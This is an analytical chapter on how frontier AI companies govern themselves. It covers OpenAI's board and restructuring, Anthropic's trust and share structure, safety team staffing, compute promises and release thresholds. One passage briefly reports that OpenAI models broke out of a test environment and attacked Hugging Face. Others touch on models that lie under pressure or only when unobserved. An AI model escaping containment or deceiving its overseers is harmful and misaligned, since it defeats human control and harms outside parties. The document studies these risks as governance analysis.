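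By then OpenAI had long needed more money than donations could provide. In 2019 it had created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest investors. The nonprofit's board kept control, and the subsidiary's operating agreement advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

The board used its control on November 17, 2023, when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Altman returned four days later after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many also stood to make money from a planned sale of employee shares, which the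 firing had put in doubt.

Legally, OpenAI's nonprofit structure worked as designed. Investors had no vote on Sam Altman's dismissal, and no court reversed it. But the directors couldn't run the company without its staff, and they never gave the staff a convincing reason for the dismissal. Anyone designing a similar board should ask how its members would explain such a decision to employees on the first morning, and whether employees would lose a lot of money by accepting that explanation.

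The crisis is weaker evidence about whether the board could have stopped a dangerous model. According to OpenAI's summary of an independent review, the board fired Altman because of a breakdown in trust between them, not because of concerns about product safety. A board that delayed a single launch and published its reasons might have met much less resistance.

### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California examined the plan, and former employees campaigned against it. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

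OpenAI completed the restructuring that October. The business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, with no caps on investors' returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft held about 27 percent of the shares.

Delaware's attorney general obtained conditions that go well beyond the ordinary balancing duty. On safety and security questions, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. At the time of the restructuring, every other Foundation director sat on both boards, so the Foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves.

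The attorneys general had this influence because OpenAI had started as a charity, and they had a duty to ensure that its assets served its charitable purpose. No official has comparable power over a young company founded as an ordinary business, or even as a public benefit corporation.

OpenAI also changed how it described its mission in its tax filings. In the filing for 2016, it aimed to benefit "humanity as a whole", without the need to generate a financial return, and to share its plans openly. It soon dropped the part about openness. In the filing for 2023, it still described AI that "safely benefits humanity" without the need for a financial return. In the filing for 2024, it left out both safety and the financial clause, and described its mission only as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

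In OpenAI's shortened mission statement, the missing words about financial return are more telling than the missing "safely", which critics focused on, because OpenAI had by then removed the limits on what investors could earn. The shorter wording comes from the 2018 Charter, and the 2025 conditions gave safety more legal force than the word "safely" had in a tax return.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

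Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, wanted a board that could resist investors without putting a nonprofit in control of the company. So they added an unusual shareholder, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to a public benefit corporation.

1. The trust holds a special Class T share. The share earns no money and carries no vote on general business, but it lets the trust elect and remove most of Anthropic's directors.
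2. Up to five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic decide how to use it. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees choose new ones.
3. Anthropic must tell the trustees in advance about certain major actions, and they can ask for information.
4. If the trustees object to something, they act through the directors they elect. As Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out, they have no authority of their own over strategy or daily management.

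The trust's power to elect Anthropic's directors grew in stages. Morley, Berger and Simmerman helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers. Their *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a right to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. By 2026 the trust could elect four of seven.

The trust had the right to a board majority but didn't always hold one. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and in early October the trust still hadn't filled the seat. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the vacancy left the trust's appointees with three of the six occupied seats, and the certificate then in force allowed the chief executive to break a tie.

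Anthropic then changed the balance of voting power when it went public. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the general vote, enough to elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Other employees receive shares that carry votes only on limited matters.

One of those matters, a reported check on one of the trust's four seats, could be decisive. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarizes TechCrunch's account of how it works. If the trust picks someone for that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the question to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, sits on the committee.

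Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. This is true for control of the board, since the founders elect three directors, the trust freely chooses three, and the employees settle the seventh in a dispute. This protects the company against foolish trustees, but it also means that trustees who wanted a halt might be unable to assemble a board that would order one if the founders and most staff were opposed.

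Shareholders may have another way around the trustees. The 2023 design included a "failsafe" that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raises the possibility that shareholders could abolish the trust. loops found no such override in the certificate and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October 2026. Morley and colleagues write that the company and some long-standing shareholders can enforce that agreement, but they don't mention any such right for the public.

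The trust has appointed directors, but it is not publicly known to have overruled management. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause without any known objection from the trustees. They may have agreed with the change or argued against it in private. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety, and its membership fits that description. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four in office in October 2026 as the head of a global health organization, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

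Anthropic has at least planned for its founders' departure. Lichtenberg explains that the founders' special share disappears after fewer than three of the seven have remained at the company for 90 days in a row, while the trust's share does not expire. The trust should therefore gain influence as the founders leave.

Anthropic's outside investors have little formal power for now, and large partners such as Amazon and Google hold shares that generally carry no votes. This gives the mission only limited protection, because investors can apply pressure without votes. In 2023, OpenAI's investors had no vote over Sam Altman's job but still helped bring him back.

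### Founder control at the young companies

xAI, Thinking Machines Lab and SSI have announced nothing like Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation. They depend mostly on whoever is in charge.

xAI did begin with a legal safeguard. Musk incorporated it in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the form. CNBC reported in August 2025, using state records, that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024. The company hadn't announced the change, and a year after it one of Musk's lawyers still described xAI as a benefit corporation in a court filing. Musk was meanwhile accusing OpenAI in court of abandoning its own mission. SpaceX, which Musk also controls, took over xAI in February 2026. The safeguard had lasted about 14 months, and its removal apparently met no resistance.

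Thinking Machines is reportedly a public benefit corporation, but the voting rights of its founder, Mira Murati, matter more. The Information reported in 2025 that she has one more board vote than all the other directors combined. On a board of five, she would have five votes to the others' four. The founding team also reportedly holds shares with 100 times the usual voting power and has let Murati vote them. This control would make it very hard for investors to force her to drop the mission, but it would also leave the other directors unable to hold her to it.

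When it launched, SSI wrote that its business model meant safety and progress were "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". SSI has no customers to pressure it, but investors who have put in billions of dollars will eventually want a return. SSI has also published no rule that would make the claim legally binding. It could, for example, write into its certificate of incorporation that it may not sell a product without the consent of a director who owns no shares.

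Several founders have already left their companies. Daniel Gross, one of SSI's three founders and its chief executive, left in June 2025 and joined Meta, which had earlier tried to buy SSI. Sutskever replaced him as chief executive. Andrew Tulloch left Thinking Machines for Meta in October 2025, and in January 2026 two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI. Half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026.

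None of these departures removed the person with the most control, so they didn't directly threaten the missions, but they show how quickly a founding team can break up when larger companies are hiring. A mission that depends on Murati or Sutskever could be at risk as soon as that founder takes another job, so an investor or new employee should ask what would then happen to the founder's votes.

### How firmly to lock a mission

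The case for locking a mission is that the mission can become harder to keep as the company grows. A company with 20 employees and no product gives up almost nothing by promising to put safety first. Keeping that promise may cost billions once a competitor is about to release a stronger model, and by then the people who decide often own very valuable shares. If they can cancel the promise with an ordinary vote, staff who joined because of it have been relying on the leaders' goodwill all along. A lock also helps leaders who want to keep the promise, because they can tell investors that they have no choice.

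But founders also make mistakes, and a binding mission preserves their bad judgment as well as their good judgment. OpenAI committed early to openness, but by 2018 it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published. A rigid duty to open-source everything could have forced it to release models it considered dangerous. Anthropic makes a similar argument about its trust, which it calls an experiment because few people get such a structure right the first time. If Musk is wrong that a curious AI would be kind to humans, binding xAI to that theory forever would make matters worse.

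Cost is a weaker argument against locks. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that public benefit status might lead some investors to discount Anthropic's shares. But investors have often accepted weak voting rights. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies that went public with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Stronger companies may find it easier to demand such terms, so the data don't show that founder control improves returns.

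A sensible compromise is to make the purpose hard to change and leave the methods flexible. "Prevent our systems from causing a catastrophe" will probably still be a good aim in ten years, while a particular training technique or publishing policy may not be. The certificate could require 90 days' public notice of any change to the purpose, written reasons, and the consent of people who won't profit from the change. Under that rule, xAI could still have dropped its benefit status, but the change would not have gone unnoticed for more than a year.

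## Staffing safety research and giving it authority

Legal documents can preserve a company's purpose, but employees do the safety research, and their managers decide how many chips they get and whether anyone has to listen to them. A new company faces four choices about how to organize this work, usually before it has any results to guide it.

| Choice | Case for the first option | Case for the second option | Signs of failure |
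|---|---|---|---|
| A separate safety team, or safety work in every team | Someone sees all the risks and doesn't answer to the people launching the product | Researchers sit next to the engineers who can fix a problem | Separate: nobody acts on the team's reports. Spread out: nobody can say who is responsible for a given danger |
| A reserved share of computing power, or none | Long-term research doesn't lose out to every launch | Chips go wherever they are most useful that week | Reserved: managers relabel product work as safety. None: they refuse most requests |
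| Advice to the chief executive, or power to delay a release | One person weighs everything and takes the blame | Someone with no sales target can stop a launch | Advice: leaders overrule it and keep no record. Power: colleagues hide problems from whoever holds it |
| Publication, or secrecy | Outsiders can find mistakes, and good researchers want to publish | Rivals and criminals don't learn dangerous details | Publication: papers help attackers. Secrecy: outsiders learn about problems from leaks |

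Whether to have a separate safety team matters more as a company grows. In a company of 15 people sharing one room, such a team is separate in little more than name, but in a larger company it can become isolated. Safety experts told a reporter in 2024 that walling off a safety team can create an "us-versus-them dynamic", according to The Information's *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders*.

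A company can also embed some safety researchers in other teams and keep others separate. Alignment researchers want to change how the company trains its models, so they benefit from working with the training team. Evaluators have more reason to stay separate, because a bad result from them may delay a launch that their colleagues have worked on for months.

### OpenAI's promise to Superalignment

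OpenAI made the best-known attempt to combine a separate team with reserved computing power. In July 2023, it announced Superalignment, a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike that would try to learn within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes a plan to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then scale up its work with vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

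The team's main published result was *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a December 2023 paper by Collin Burns and colleagues. The researchers used a weak model as a stand-in for people, who may one day have to supervise systems smarter than they are.

1. They trained a weak model, roughly as capable as GPT-2 from 2019, on questions with correct answers.
2. The weak model then answered new questions and got some of them wrong.
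3. They trained the much stronger GPT-4 on these flawed answers.
4. They compared the result with a GPT-4 trained on correct answers.

They measured success as the share of the gap that GPT-4 closed between the weak model and a version of GPT-4 trained on correct answers. If the weak model scores 60 percent, GPT-4 trained on its answers scores 72, and GPT-4 trained on correct answers scores 90, the share is (72 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 40 percent. When they changed the training to let GPT-4 rely on its own confident answers, it performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on standard language tasks. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, a task closer to how companies align their models. Even so, this was a respectable result for a team of about 25 in its first five months.

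OpenAI apparently didn't keep its promise of 20 percent of its computing power. Six people familiar with the team told Kahn (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024) that it never received close to that share. The team's computing budget came from the company's ordinary quarterly allocation, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Tech Brew, summarizing a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

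The wording also made the promise hard to check. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether it meant 20 percent each year for four years or 5 percent a year. The first reading gives four times as much as the second. Under a third, OpenAI could have provided 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The team lasted about ten months, so OpenAI could have kept that version of the promise while giving the team almost nothing. OpenAI had also written that it expected "many teams to contribute", so it might have counted the chips those teams used toward the total.

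The promise would also have shrunk in relative terms, because it covered only the computing power secured by July 2023. If a company's total triples every year, 20 percent of the starting amount is less than 7 percent of the total after one year and about 2 percent after two.

A company that wants to make a promise outsiders can check could reserve 10 percent of its chip-hours each quarter for safety research, on the same generation of chips that other teams use, and publish how much its safety researchers used. But some safety research needs little computing power, so part of the reserve might sit idle.

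### How the team ended

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of chips began. Five said it got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, while one said the team had been short from the start. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman and never returned to work at OpenAI after Altman's reinstatement. According to the sources, he was the only person on the team with enough influence to win its share of chips. If that is right, the team's budget depended on who was defending it, which is typical of the lowest level of the maturity scale.

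Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI disbanded the team and folded its work into its broader research (Goldman, 2024). Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and said the company needed to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models under development much more than theories about controlling future ones.

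That is a defensible research strategy, but it differs from the one OpenAI had announced ten months earlier. Many of the people who could have continued the original work also left. Fortune (2024) lists eight more departures by August, including Burns and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders.

Sutskever founded SSI a month after he resigned. Mira Murati, who went on to run Thinking Machines Lab, was OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time. According to Kahn's sources, she was among those involved in refusing the team's requests, and she didn't respond to his questions. This doesn't prove that she was indifferent to safety, because chips were scarce and every team wanted more of them, but it gives an investor in Thinking Machines Lab a good reason to ask how the company divides its computing power.

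### Mission Alignment and Preparedness

OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams. OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to promote the company's mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the change was routine for a fast-moving company and that the work would continue elsewhere. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" but had left OpenAI by August. The closure is weak evidence of a decline in safety research because, despite its name, the team mainly did other work.

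The Preparedness team had the more important job of assessing whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026. Weeks earlier, OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI denies the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said in a statement added to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). According to the statement, research leaders for three areas (cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement) report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times hasn't withdrawn its story. In both accounts, senior staff now handle separate dangers, so the dispute is partly about whether three leaders who report to the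 same person still count as a team.

TNW gives the case for each arrangement. A central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, while specialists inside the engineering teams can influence a model as it develops. But splitting the work may leave nobody with a view of all the risks, and the specialists may report to people who want to launch. The reporting problem is less serious if the specialists report to a head of safety, as OpenAI says they do.

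In early August, OpenAI slowed development of its next model because the model's hacking ability had reached what the company called a critical threshold. Somebody at OpenAI therefore still had the authority to act on a dangerous result, although the company hasn't said who made the decision.

Turnover may be a bigger problem than the organization chart. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, but he moved to research on self-improving AI after only about five months. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, have left. A company with that many departures will probably lose unwritten knowledge about how to test a model, even if its written procedures survive.

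### Anthropic's first two years

When Anthropic started in 2021, by contrast, safety research was a large part of the whole company's work. It had no public product until March 2023, so its researchers weren't competing with a sales team for attention. They trained models, studied how the models worked inside, and tested ways to make them helpful and harmless.

In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic sorted its technical research into three kinds. Capabilities research made models generally more capable. Work on "alignment capabilities" developed better ways to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" tested whether those methods worked. Anthropic compared the last two to a blue team that builds defenses and a red team that attacks them. This division kept some of the independence of a separate safety team without removing its members from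 the main research.

*Constitutional AI*, a paper from December 2022, shows how much the company blended its roles. The researchers had a model criticize and rewrite its own answers according to a list of written principles, then trained it on the results. The paper's 51 authors include several founders and engineers who worked on infrastructure, so it would be hard to say how many were safety staff.

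Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and, by its own account, decided to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. This is better evidence of priorities than a team's name, because Anthropic probably lost customers by waiting. But the founders made that choice without a written policy on when to hold a model back, which Anthropic didn't have until September 2023. Until then, an employee who thought a model was too dangerous had to rely on leaders sharing the concern.

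Anthropic published much of its safety research and generally kept its capabilities research private to avoid speeding up the field. A young company can copy this policy fairly easily, though the two kinds of research are hard to separate in practice. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

Secrecy about research is easier to defend than secrecy about how a company treats warnings. OpenAI used to require departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they criticized the company. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it, and he promised to fix the paperwork. By then the provision had helped keep people quiet. Kahn's sources on Superalignment spoke anonymously, and some were afraid of losing their shares.

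### xAI's missing team

*Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin) reports that xAI's AI safety team had just two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons with Grok. In early December 2025, three senior employees who helped oversee product safety, AI safety and the model's behavior announced that they were leaving.

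Later that month, xAI made its image-editing tools available to anyone with an account on X, Musk's social network. Safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers that AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images, and they had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimates that Grok then produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. A larger safety team might not have prevented this, since management had already ignored warnings. But it doesn't take much money to make sure safety staff know whom to warn.

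Former xAI employees say the company had nearly given up on safety. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quotes one who said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk saw safety measures as censorship. "Zero" is probably an exaggeration, because xAI did have some filters. Devin Kim, a former engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). In February 2026, xAI also lost co-founder Jimmy Ba, who had led both research and safety, according to Fortune (2026). Combining those jobs puts one person in charge of both making the model stronger and deciding whether it is too dangerous.

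xAI and Musk didn't respond to detailed questions from Siddiqui and colleagues, but xAI did start recruiting more safety staff after the scandal. Musk replied to other former employees' criticism on X in February, writing that "everyone's job is safety" and that a safety department with no power would exist only to reassure outsiders. He added that Tesla and SpaceX have no safety teams.

Musk is right that a powerless safety department is worth little. But SpaceX has flight safety specialists, even though its other engineers also care about safety. Rocket engineers find out quickly when they have made a mistake, while an AI engineer whose model helps someone plan a biological attack might never hear about it. Sharing responsibility for safety is therefore less likely to work at an AI company unless someone is assigned to look for such problems.

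In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks, relied on public material and a survey that xAI hadn't answered, so xAI could have had a team that outsiders didn't know about. But the finding and the former employees' accounts together make it unlikely that xAI had a capable and well-staffed team in mid-2026.

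### What Thinking Machines and Reflection disclose

Thinking Machines says it has a safety team and is hiring for it, but it doesn't give a headcount or explain who can stop a release. It plans to publish a more detailed framework that includes "stop conditions". The company hired four outside organizations to test Inkling, so even a small safety team could have arranged extensive testing, but someone inside the company would still have needed to judge the results and act on them.

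When Reflection AI announced its open-model plans in October 2025, it promised to invest in evaluations before release and in research to prevent misuse. It didn't say how many people would do this work or who could hold back a model. Leaving out who has that authority is the more serious omission for a company that publishes weights, because nobody can reverse a bad release. A prospective employee could reasonably ask both companies who signs off on a release and what happens if that person refuses.

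### Counting safety staff

When an AI company says that a large share of its staff works on safety, that share depends heavily on whom it counts.

| Who counts as safety staff | People | Share of 250 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | 6 | 2.4% |
| Also evaluators of dangerous capabilities | 11 | 4.4% |
| Also product-safety staff, such as those who handle abuse and complaints | 35 | 14% |

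The company could honestly report 22 percent by adding 20 engineers who each spend a tenth of their time on safety, although together they do the work of only two full-time people. It could also honestly report 23 percent by leaving its 100 sales and office staff out of the total and counting the same 35 people as a share of technical employees. At xAI, the percentage would similarly depend on whether the total includes the hundreds of "AI tutors" who label Grok's answers.

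Figures for real companies also depend on who counts as safety staff. Superalignment's 25 or so members were about 3 percent of the roughly 770 people OpenAI employed in November 2023. But other OpenAI staff worked on misuse and ChatGPT's safety, so the company's share was higher under the broadest definition. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used another definition in August 2024, when he estimated that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained.

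Anyone comparing two companies should therefore ask for the number of full-time-equivalent staff in each of the three kinds of safety work. The trend within one company is often more informative than the level. If the share of alignment researchers falls from 5 percent to 1 percent while product-safety staff grow, the overall figure for safety staff could rise even though the company is doing less about loss of control.

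### Who can delay a release

Even an accurate headcount is weak evidence of whether safety staff can change what a company does. One company might have 40 evaluators who send a report to the chief executive two days before each launch, while another has five who must sign off before a launch can go ahead. The 40 would probably produce better reports, but if both groups found something alarming, the five would be more likely to prevent harm, because their company would have to respond before releasing the model.

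More commonly, internal safety bodies only advise. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results of risk tests, but the company's leaders can overrule it. The Future of Life Institute recommends removing that power. The institute also found it unclear whether any internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a release without the executives' agreement.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the launch decision with the chief executive, who can weigh the risk against other considerations and is clearly responsible if things go wrong. Evaluators with a veto might use it too often, since people would blame them for a disaster but not for delaying a useful product. Colleagues might also start hiding bad news from them. But the chief executive is usually under the most pressure to launch, and often owns a lot of shares.

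As a compromise, a young company could let its head of evaluations delay any release for 30 days. Only the board could shorten the delay, and it would have to record its reasons. That would leave time for another round of testing without letting one employee block a product forever. The company should also protect the job and pay of the head of evaluations during the delay, because a chief executive who could fire that person would effectively control the delay.

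Requirements to set up a safety team don't settle who has power over a model's release. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that six companies, including xAI's owner, SpaceX, have until December 31, 2026, to form internal teams that monitor the safety of their models. The White House agreement behind the deadline is voluntary and carries no penalties. SpaceX could apparently meet the requirement with a team that monitors Grok closely but has no say over its release.

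## Setting risk thresholds before a model reaches the frontier

Whoever has the power to delay a release also needs to know which test results should lead to a delay. A safety framework sets these limits in advance. A young company should write its first framework before its first large training run, while it has no finished model to sell. Once a model exists, staff can see which limits it would exceed, which makes it hard to discuss the limits separately from that model.

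METR sorts the contents of published frameworks into nine elements. The table turns them into questions, with answers that a small company might give.

| Decision | Example of a usable answer |
|---|---|
| Which abilities are too dangerous? | Helping someone with basic biology training make a known pathogen |
| How hard do testers try to draw them out? | They train away refusals, add tools and spend at least two weeks |
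| When do they test? | Before every release and at least every six months |
| How well must the company protect the weights? | Well enough to stop a criminal gang from stealing them |
| Which safeguards does a release need? | Filters that outside testers can't get past in 100 hours |
| What stops a release? | A crossed threshold without those safeguards |
| What stops further training? | A crossed threshold without that protection for the weights |
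| Who checks that staff follow the rules? | A named employee and an outside auditor |
| How can the company change the rules? | A committee approves the change, and the company publishes it |

Stopping training is a separate decision from stopping a release because a thief or a reckless employee can misuse a model that the company never released. It is also harder to promise. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks it compared in December 2025, and Anthropic, one of the eight, has since dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Only seven of the twelve committed the company to eliciting a model's full capabilities when testing it, and without that, the other answers are hard to trust.

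### METR's template for companies behind the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a policy template for companies whose models are well behind the best. To keep costs down, a company using it runs expensive tests only on models that do too well on cheap ones.

1. General ability. The company runs ordinary public tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The template's example of a limit is the frontier of early 2024. A model that falls short of that on every test is unlikely to have an unusual talent for causing disasters.
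2. Early warning. The company also runs cheap tests that are closer to the dangers, such as correcting laboratory protocols or finding vulnerabilities in software. METR calls these limits "pre-hazard thresholds" and recommends setting them well below the scores of human experts.
3. Dangerous capabilities. If a model crosses any limit in the first two groups, or if the company trained it specially on biological or chemical data, much stricter rules apply. The thresholds now describe what a person could do with the model, and each one comes with required safeguards.

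METR leaves the limits blank but provides scores from 2024 models and human experts for comparison. Suppose a company of 60 people sets those limits and then tests a new model.

| Test | Scores for comparison | Company's limit | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | GPT-4o: 76.6% | 70% | 64% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols, multiple choice) | Experts: 79%; GPT-4o: 57.4% | 50% | **58%** |
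| BioLP-bench (finding a mistake in a protocol) | Average expert: 38.4%; GPT-4o: 20% | 18% | 14% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 48.8% | 40% | 33% |

The model has crossed one limit out of four, which is enough to trigger the stricter rules.

1. The employee responsible for testing tells the chief executive, the outside auditor and the rest of the company that the stricter rules have taken effect.
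2. Testers look for tasks that a model would have to manage in order to help build a weapon, and check whether this one fails them. They build a helpful-only variant, give it tools and try many prompts, because a thief with the weights could do the same. Suppose the variant misses most of the mistakes in longer protocols. In a trial large enough to detect a substantial difference, novices who use it do no better at harmless laboratory tasks than novices with a search engine.
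3. The testers write a report on what the model can't do and how much further the company could safely train it. A committee and an outside organization decide whether the evidence is good enough.
4. If they accept the report, the company can release the model. If they don't, the company needs refusals and filters strong enough to deny a malicious user meaningful help, and security that would keep out most criminal groups and disloyal employees. It halts development and release until it has both.

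The company repeats the process at least every six months, and whenever it trains a model with at least four times as much effective computing power (which accounts for better training methods). A company that triples its computing power every year would take about 15 months to quadruple it, so the six-month rule would usually apply first.

The cheap tests are much better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at confirming one. A model that can't spot an obvious mistake in a protocol probably can't guide a novice through a harder one. But a model might score well only because it has read many protocols, so the 58 percent in the example is a reason to test further, not evidence that the model is dangerous. If it is a false alarm, the company will have spent a few weeks on testing.

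A bigger problem with the template is that its limits date from 2024. A company that starts in late 2026 by customizing a strong open-weight model would probably cross them on its first day. It might be tempted to raise them to just behind the current frontier and call itself "pre-frontier" again. The usual defense of such a move is based on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models already make possible. If ten equally capable models are available, an eleventh may change little.

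That argument is reasonable for some releases but a bad basis for an early-warning limit. The dangerous level doesn't change, so a limit that rises with the frontier will eventually pass it. The existing models may also have safeguards that the new one lacks. A company in this position should start with the third stage.

A company that reaches the frontier will need more than the template. METR warns that the template's stricter rules may not be adequate for companies building the most advanced models. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is fuller and also covers who is responsible for each risk and what resources they get. Neither document solves the problem that filters can't protect open-weight models.

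### Magic's trigger

Magic, a coding start-up founded in 2022, published its AGI Readiness Policy in July 2024, when it was tiny compared with the leading labs. The policy resembled the early stages of METR's template but relied mainly on one public test, LiveCodeBench. If a model scored above 50 percent at the end of training, Magic would add a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations to the policy. If the evaluations weren't ready by then, it would halt further development. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48.8 percent on that spring's problems, which suggests that Magic had set the threshold roughly at the frontier at the time.

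Magic named four dangers: cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that copy and sustain themselves, and "potentially" biological weapons. A model would reach its biological threshold, which METR quotes, if with it "a non-expert malicious actor can synthesize a viable pandemic agent" or an expert could create a new biological threat. Magic described its thresholds as illustrative and promised to develop detailed tests with experts before it deployed frontier coding models.

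A programming score was a sensible trigger for a company that sold programming tools. The test was inexpensive to run, Magic had to run something like it anyway, and it was clear whether a score exceeded the threshold of 50. But the score was a poor warning of biological risk, since a model can learn a lot of virology without becoming a better programmer. Magic had also put off the hardest work, which was deciding what results would keep a model off the market. It had said only when it would start looking for dangerous capabilities, and METR found no conditions in the policy for halting a deployment.

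METR still counted Magic's policy among the twelve published frameworks in December 2025. Magic hasn't publicly reported crossing its trigger, and it never became a major supplier of frontier models, so outsiders have had no chance to see whether it would keep its promise to stop.

### xAI's published limits

xAI's framework has had more practical importance because the company keeps releasing models. In the December 2025 version, xAI (2025) gave two numerical conditions for releasing one.

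- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The questions came from an internal set that xAI built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization.
- The model must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

Neither is a capability threshold, because both measure how the finished model behaves, including its refusals, rather than what it could do. A limit of 1 in 20 is also rather loose against a patient attacker. Suppose each new wording of a forbidden question has an independent 5 percent chance of getting an answer. Someone who tries 20 wordings then has about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95^20) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be much lower, but a company should measure it.

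The second condition is even looser, since a model that lied in 49 percent of the test's cases would pass. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critic on the forum LessWrong objected that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". That is a little overstated, because people will struggle to supervise a model that lies under mild pressure. But a good score on MASK would be weak evidence about a model that lies only when it expects not to be caught.

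xAI did better on the details of biological misuse. It listed the steps at which its models should withhold help, such as evading controls on laboratory supplies and growing pathogens in animal cells, and it used filters to block those topics. An engineer can build and test such a filter, which is hard to do with a general promise to prevent bioterrorism.

The current version, which took effect on June 30 (xAI, 2026), contains neither of the two limits nor any other numerical threshold. It is broader in some ways, since it covers manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and commits xAI to a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. It refers to "risk tiers" for each danger but doesn't describe them. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that several companies' updated frameworks, including xAI's, lacked numerical thresholds or didn't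 make clear who decides.

The missing numbers became a practical problem in August, when xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reported that the model scored below the framework's safety thresholds on "dual-use" knowledge, meaning knowledge useful for both legitimate research and weapons. The card cites the June framework, which contains no such thresholds.

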